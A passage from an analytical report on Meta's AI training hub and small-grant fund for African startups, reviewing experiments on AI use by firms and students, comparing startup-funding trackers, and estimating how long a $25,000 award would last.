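AI may change the choice, because a firm can now hand some of the work to software. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (September 2026) introduced Muse for Small Business, an AI agent that works in the background towards a firm's goals. Using it is closer to hiring a specialist than to taking a course. If such an agent ran the tailor's campaign well, she would have little need for Meta's training on Advantage+.

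She would need to know how to supervise it, however. A marketing specialist can visit the shop and notice that the tailor has no time to sew more dresses before Christmas, but the tailor would have to tell an agent this. Meta also earns money when firms buy advertisements, so an owner should be able to tell whether a bigger advertising budget brings in more than it costs. For example, if the tailor spends 5,000 naira on advertisements and sells two extra dresses at a profit of 2,000 naira each, she has lost 1,000 naira, however many people clicked. A short course on checking an agent's work might be more valuable in 2027 than a long one on doing the work by hand. Neither the Kenyan nor the Nigerian trial tested such a course.

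### What startups gained from examples

Another experiment is more relevant to AI Academy, and its results are much more encouraging. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 startups aiming for fast growth. Koning also worked on the Kenyan trial.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a ten-week programme that gave every startup access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI. The others went to workshops on general entrepreneurship instead.

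The startups that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, and their demand for workers was about the same.

The cases addressed what Kim and colleagues call "the mapping problem": a company may have good AI tools and skilled staff and still not know where in its work AI would be worth using. Many founders begin with something obvious, such as a chatbot for customers. One startup in the trial, which had no technical staff, went further and built a system that sorted documents, checked whether they complied with the rules and priced bids. During the programme, the startup's revenue went from nothing to $40,000, from four customers.

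Both groups had technical training, so the trial measured what the examples added and can't establish whether the technical training itself works. The 2026 academies included a good deal of technical teaching, such as the Nigerian course on writing prompts for Llama. On this evidence, Meta should make sure that founders also see in detail how other companies use AI throughout the business. Ideally, the cases would include African firms, since a founder in Mombasa has different suppliers and customers from one in San Francisco, and a different risk of power cuts.

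The average gain is also a poor guide to what a typical startup should expect, because the largest increases in revenue were among the top tenth of firms. Suppose 100 startups would each have earned $1,000 without the cases. If the cases raise ten of them to $10,000 and don't change the other 90, the average is $1,900, or 1.9 times as much. The real results were surely less extreme than this, but if an academy trained 40 startups, four of them might get most of the benefit.

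In both the newer trial and the Kenyan one, the strongest firms gained the most. The newer trial found a large average benefit, though, while the Kenyan trial found none. Better models are one possible reason. But the Kenyan trial gave business owners such as shopkeepers advice on WhatsApp, while the newer one gave startup founders free credits and a ten-week course, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

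The fall in demand for investment is relevant when comparing the hub with the grant. If founders who learn to use AI well can grow with less outside money, a good course might be worth more to some of them than a $20,000 award, and it would also be available to all the startups that don't win one. This would apply most to software companies, because a company that needs fifty pairs of Meta's glasses for a pilot still has to buy them.

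*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports a smaller trial, with 52 students, 16 of them in the control group. Students who had practised with an AI system called Vantage wrote business plans that scored 67.6% on average, compared with 60.5% for those who had not. The difference of 7.1 percentage points was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the data are compatible with a true effect of anywhere from almost nothing to about 14 points.

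A better plan may not lead to a better business either, as the judges' scores in YouWiN! showed. Practice with an AI system might therefore help someone win a place in a pitchathon without making the company more likely to succeed. That would still benefit the applicant, but if everyone in the contest practised, nobody would gain an advantage, and the judges would have even less information for choosing between applicants.

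### AI lessons in Nigerian schools

No experiment described here directly tests the AI Literacy track, which probably has the most students. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest one, a World Bank study of after-school lessons in Benin City, in southern Nigeria.

Students in their first year of senior secondary school practised English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. A lottery decided who could attend. The study covered 759 students, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of experiments in this field.

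Students with a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those without one, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations. Girls and students who already had good marks gained the most.

The World Bank's researchers equate these gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This implies that an ordinary year in such schools adds only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the comparison reflects how little students normally learn as well as how much they learned from the programme. It does not show that six weeks with a chatbot can replace two years of school.

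The study also can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of the extra English lessons, teacher's attention and computer time that came with it. The comparison group got no extra lessons. Six weeks of after-school English with a good teacher and no AI might have helped as much, or half as much. A third group with ordinary extra lessons would have shown how much the chatbot added.

Results elsewhere vary. The same review describes two experiments with physics students at a Chinese high school, in which AI help with homework and revision had small effects on the final exam, none statistically significant. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly a thousand high-school students in Türkiye. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved more problems while they had it, but on a later exam without it they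 scored 17% lower than students who had never used it. A version that offered hints written with teachers' help, instead of just giving answers, largely avoided this harm.

The Turkish students seem to have used the chatbot to get answers and skipped the thinking that would have taught them the method. An AI literacy course could usefully cover this problem. A student who knows about it could try each exercise alone first and then ask only for a hint. But telling students this may not change what they do, since people often know good study habits and don't follow them.

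The main difficulty in applying these experiments to the hub is that they tested AI as a way to teach English, physics or mathematics, while AI literacy lessons teach people about AI itself. The Nigerian test included some questions about AI, and students may have learned something about it, since their gain on the whole test was larger. But they were teenagers in sessions supervised by a teacher. A 45-year-old taxi driver in Cairo who opens a free lesson between fares has no teacher, may have an unreliable connection, and can stop whenever a passenger gets in.

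Meta could fill this gap more cheaply than almost anyone. If 4,600 people a day really do register, it could randomly choose half of two days' registrants to start the literacy course at once and ask the other half to wait three months. Both groups would then take the same short test, which could check, for example, whether they can spot an invented fact in a chatbot's answer. With 4,600 people in each group, the trial could detect a difference of about 3 percentage points in the pass rate, by the same formula that gave 37 points for 28 grant winners.

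In practice, fewer people would answer. If one in ten replied, or 460 in each group, the smallest difference that could be reliably detected would rise to about 9 points. The keenest students might also be more likely to reply, which could make the course look better than it is. Meta could reduce this problem by paying a small random sample to take the test, perhaps with a few dollars of mobile data, and following up until nearly all had answered.

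## How $700,000 compares with other funding

African startups raised between $3.2 billion and $4.1 billion in 2025, depending on the source. Meta's $700,000 is about 0.02% of either figure. A seed round, usually a young company's first large sale of shares, averaged $1.7 million in Africa that year, according to *2025 Africa Tech Venture Capital*, an annual report by the venture capital firm Partech. Meta's $700,000 is less than half that amount.

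### Why the totals disagree

The $4.1 billion figure comes from Partech and combines $2.4 billion in equity with $1.6 billion in debt. The lower figure comes from the funding database Africa: The Big Deal, whose founder published it in *African start-up funding rebounds in 2025* (Cuvellier Giacomelli, 2026). TechCabal, a Nigerian technology news site, counted $3.42 billion across 502 disclosed deals, according to bne IntelliNews' *African tech startups raise $3.42bn in 2025 as later-stage funding drives rebound* (2026).

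Most of the gap comes from unannounced deals, which Partech learns about by asking founders and investors in confidence. These deals made up 24% of the equity and 7% of the debt it counted. Without them, Partech's total falls to about $3.4 billion, almost the same as TechCabal's.

The trackers also count different things. Partech excludes deals below $200,000 and all grants and prizes, while The Big Deal starts at $100,000 and includes grants. Partech also excludes securitised debt (loans bundled together and sold to investors), which made up $41 million of the roughly $91 million that The Big Deal credited to the Egyptian finance company MNT-Halan in the first half of 2026. Under Partech's rules, the company's total would be about $50 million.

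Deciding which companies are African makes an even bigger difference. *Africa's Startup Spring* (2026) reported that the research firm Briter counted $3.3 billion in funding for the first half of 2026. Briter covers "Africa-focused ventures" and included $950 million for Zipline, an American company that delivers medical supplies by drone. TechCabal counted $1.44 billion, according to bne IntelliNews' *Mega-deals, debt financing and M&A drive African startup funding to $1.44bn*, and The Big Deal counted $1.36 billion. Daba Finance had the lowest count. Its quarterly figures in allAfrica's *African Tech Startups Secure $583 Million in Q3 Funding* (2026) add up to $642 million for the same six months, about a fifth of Briter's total.

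The trackers disagree on whether funding is growing. TechCabal counted $3.02 billion for January to October 2026, up 14% on the year before (allAfrica's *Afrique*, 2026). The Big Deal counted $2.16 billion for January to September, down 4% (EconoTimes' *Africa*, 2026). The extra month does not explain the opposite trends, because TechCabal's total would still be up about 12% without October, so it helps to name the tracker when quoting a trend for 2026.

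### Four countries and a few AI companies

The four African countries in Meta's fund already attract most of the continent's startup funding. The table gives each country's total in millions of dollars.

| Country | 2025, Partech | 2025, The Big Deal | Jan–Sept 2026, The Big Deal | Jan–Oct 2026, TechCabal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 604 | 614 | 445 | 518 |
| Kenya | 1,040 | Almost 1,000 | 201 | 313 |
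| Nigeria | 572 | 343 | 635 | 688 |
| South Africa | 715 | 600 | 182 | 330 |
| Share of African total | 72% | 82% | 68% | 61% |

The four countries' share of funding seems to have dropped in 2026, but one company accounts for most of the change in the first half of the year. They received 58% of funding in that period, down from 78% a year earlier. *African start-up funding holds steady YoY in H1 2026* (Cuvellier Giacomelli, 2026) reports that Spiro, which makes electric motorcycles and runs battery-swapping stations, raised about $327 million in those six months. Without Spiro, the four countries' share would have been about 76%.

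Spiro began in Benin, has an important base in Nairobi and is headquartered in Dubai. TechCabal credits Benin with $345 million, nearly all of which is presumably Spiro's. Counting Spiro under Kenya instead would roughly double Kenya's total. Similarly, The Big Deal's figure for Nigeria includes $250 million for Moove, which plans to expand its autonomous vehicle business worldwide, so much of that money may never be spent in Lagos.

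Companies whose main product is AI receive little of this funding. The head of the investor Digital Africa put their share at under 2% for the first half of 2026 (Vota, 2026, *Apply Now*). Two per cent of The Big Deal's total would be $27 million, and $700,000 is about 2.6% of that. In southern Africa, AI and machine learning made up 1.6% of venture deals in 2025, according to an industry survey (reported in Tredger, 2026, *AI’s growing influence goes beyond standalone investment deals*).

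In a more recent and higher count, *South Africa Leads Egypt on AI Funding* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that South African companies had raised about $55 million in disclosed funding for "core AI" by early November 2026, and Egyptian companies $22 million. Together, these amounts are about 9% of TechCabal's total for the two countries. Whitehead attributes South Africa's lead to a single deal, which may be the $38 million that the health company Healthleap raised in October.

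AI's share of African startup funding depends heavily on how trackers label companies. Partech points out that a lender using AI to score borrowers usually appears under financial technology. By the same logic, Neural Labs Africa, the radiology startup that won in Nairobi, would appear under health. Disrupt Africa's *The African Tech Startups Funding Report 2025* (2026) instead gives AI a separate section. Companies that mainly sell AI probably receive less than a tenth of the funding, but none of these counts shows how much other startups spend on AI.

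### Other money for African AI projects

Several funders offered African AI projects far more per award in 2026 than the $5,000 to $25,000 Meta has usually paid in the region.

| Programme | Most per award | Form | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINGUA Africa | $50,000, $100,000 or $250,000 in cash, plus $50,000, $100,000 or $400,000 in computing credits | Grant | Work on African languages; some results openly licensed |
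| MEST AI Startup Program | $100,000 | Investment | West or East African citizens aged 21 to 35; seven months' full-time training in Accra |
| Askya AI Growth Platform | $200,000, for one startup out of ten | Investment | AI at the core of the product; a paying customer or an active pilot |
| Gates Grand Challenge | $500,000 over 12 months | Grant | Family planning; existing users in one of ten African countries |

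LINGUA Africa is the closest match for a speech company like Me-Nasoma. According to Vota, the programme has separate awards for collecting language data, building models and testing applications. Recipients get credits for Microsoft's Azure and for Google Cloud, and technical help from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. The largest package is worth $650,000, nearly as much as Meta's entire fund, although more than half of it is credits.

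Recipients have to contribute openly licensed resources. The company making the Kiswahili reading aid might publish a set of invented bank letters with recordings of people reading them aloud, which its competitors could also use. The drawback of Meta's condition is that it ties the startup to Meta's products.

Applicants to the Gates-backed call may propose a new AI tool, but they must already have users, or a way to reach them, in a listed country such as Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. Egypt is not on the list. An organisation like Jacaranda Health, which texts mothers in Kenya, could qualify, but a new startup almost certainly could not. According to Vota, the funder also wants to know whether more women use contraception, and won't accept counts of messages sent or users registered as the main proof that a tool works. This is a much stricter test than Meta has set for its training hub.

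MEST, a training school for software entrepreneurs in Ghana, takes people who have no company yet. They form teams during the course, and only selected teams receive an investment, as Vota explains. Egyptians and South Africans cannot apply. A Kenyan founder could apply but would have to move to Accra for seven months, which is difficult for anyone with children or an existing business.

An investment also costs the founder more than a grant of the same size. If a founder sells a tenth of the company for $25,000 and the company is later worth $2 million, the investor's share would be worth $200,000, assuming the company issued no new shares in between. A founder who received the $25,000 as a grant would still own that tenth.

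Google's other large commitment in the region, $15 million for the Middle East and North Africa, goes to organisations that teach AI skills, so it reaches startups only indirectly. In June, Alex Okosi, Google's managing director for Africa, argued that African startups had already adopted AI but that investment had not kept pace (Abuya, 2026, *What Google's latest startup cohort says about AI in Africa*).

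Applications for all four programmes in the table closed between June and September 2026, so a founder preparing for Meta's fund can treat them as alternatives only if they reopen in 2027.

### How long $25,000 would last

A $25,000 award would pay for about eight months' work on the reading aid, under the assumptions below. The cost of the glasses is their South African price, converted from rand. The other costs are illustrative, and engineers' pay in Lagos and Nairobi varies widely.

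| Item | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | One person at $30,000 a year | $2,500 a month |
| Model access | 10,000 letters at $0.002 each, and a $100 AI coding assistant | $120 a month |
| Rented computing | Storage and a small server | $200 a month |
| Glasses | Three pairs at R8,999 | About $1,550, once |

The monthly costs come to $2,820, so the award would last

($25,000 − $1,550) ÷ $2,820 ≈ 8.3 months.

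This assumes that the founder takes no salary and pays no rent, legal fees or tax on the grant. Wages use up more than four fifths of the money, so how long it lasts depends mostly on how many engineers the company hires and what it pays them. With one less experienced engineer at $1,200 a month, the award would last 15 months. With two engineers at the higher salary, it would last just over four months. The $5,000 prize from the Nairobi pitchathon would last about five weeks after the company bought the glasses.

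Computing credits would help this reading-aid company little. Even if a cloud provider covered all its server and letter-processing costs, the award would last only about three weeks longer, so $25,000 in cash is worth far more to the company than $100,000 in credits. Credits would be more useful to a team training its own speech model in Hausa, because computing could easily be its largest cost. Founders should therefore compare offers by the bills each one would cover.

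At the same monthly rate, the whole $700,000 would pay about twenty engineers for a year, or roughly three in each of the seven countries.

### Small for Meta, large for a new company

Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. At that rate, it spends $700,000 in a little over two and a half minutes. In October, it also announced a plan to raise about $95 billion for AI by selling $22.5 billion in ordinary shares and $12.5 billion in securities tied to preferred shares, then another $60 billion of shares later. The $700,000 fund for Africa, the Middle East and Turkey is about 0.0007% of that $95 billion.

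These comparisons are a little unfair, because Meta expects its data centres to earn money and few companies give away a fixed proportion of what they invest. But they show that cost was not the reason for keeping the fund small, since Meta could have made it ten times larger without visibly affecting its accounts.

A sum that is trivial to Meta can decide whether a new company survives, especially when early investment is scarce. Only 100 African companies raised between $100,000 and $1 million in the first half of 2026, down from 179 in the previous six months, according to Cuvellier Giacomelli. Whitehead raised the same concern about AI startups in *Africa Has More AI Founders and Fewer First Cheques* (2026). TechCabal reported in *African Startup Funding Hits $2.1 Billion in 2026* (2026) that founders at the earliest stage increasingly rely on government grants and fellowships instead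 of venture capital.

A small grant could help a company cross this gap. Askya would consider only startups with a paying customer or an active pilot, and eight months of an engineer's time might get the reading aid into a pilot at a school for the blind. The company could then apply for $200,000 for which it had been ineligible. The lasting gains from $9,000 grants in the Kenyan trial also suggest that modest sums can matter.

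The money would reach very few companies, though. If the new fund attracted as many applications as Meta's 2025 accelerator and made 28 awards of $25,000, about one applicant in fifty would receive one.

### What the totals leave out

The new grants will probably never appear in some of the best-known funding statistics. Partech excludes grants of any size, and an award of $25,000 is far below The Big Deal's $100,000 threshold. If the fund kept twenty startups from closing, neither total would change until those startups raised money elsewhere.

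Funding data is also least complete for companies at the stage Meta is likely to support. In 2025, the parties fully disclosed only 46% of the seed deals that Partech counted, compared with 66% of later-stage deals. Partech learns of some of the rest through its network, but an informal loan, such as $15,000 from a founder's uncle, is unlikely to appear in any database. Revenue is missing too, although it may be the best sign that a young company is doing well.

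The totals can also make founders look richer than they are. Debt, which companies have to repay, made up 41% of the funding in 2025 (Partech, 2026). The $100 million that The Big Deal counts for the payments company Flutterwave in 2026 is an estimate, because Flutterwave never disclosed the amount.

Most importantly, a funding total measures how much investors put in, not what startups achieved with it. It would include $1 million for a startup that raised that amount and closed a year later, but nothing for one that received $25,000, found 500 paying customers and never needed an investor. TechCabal counted more than twenty African startups that closed or cut back in some markets in 2026, even as it recorded more money going into the sector. Twiga Foods, a Kenyan company that supplied small shops, went into administration, and YoLa Fresh, in Morocco, shut down after failing to raise its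 next round.
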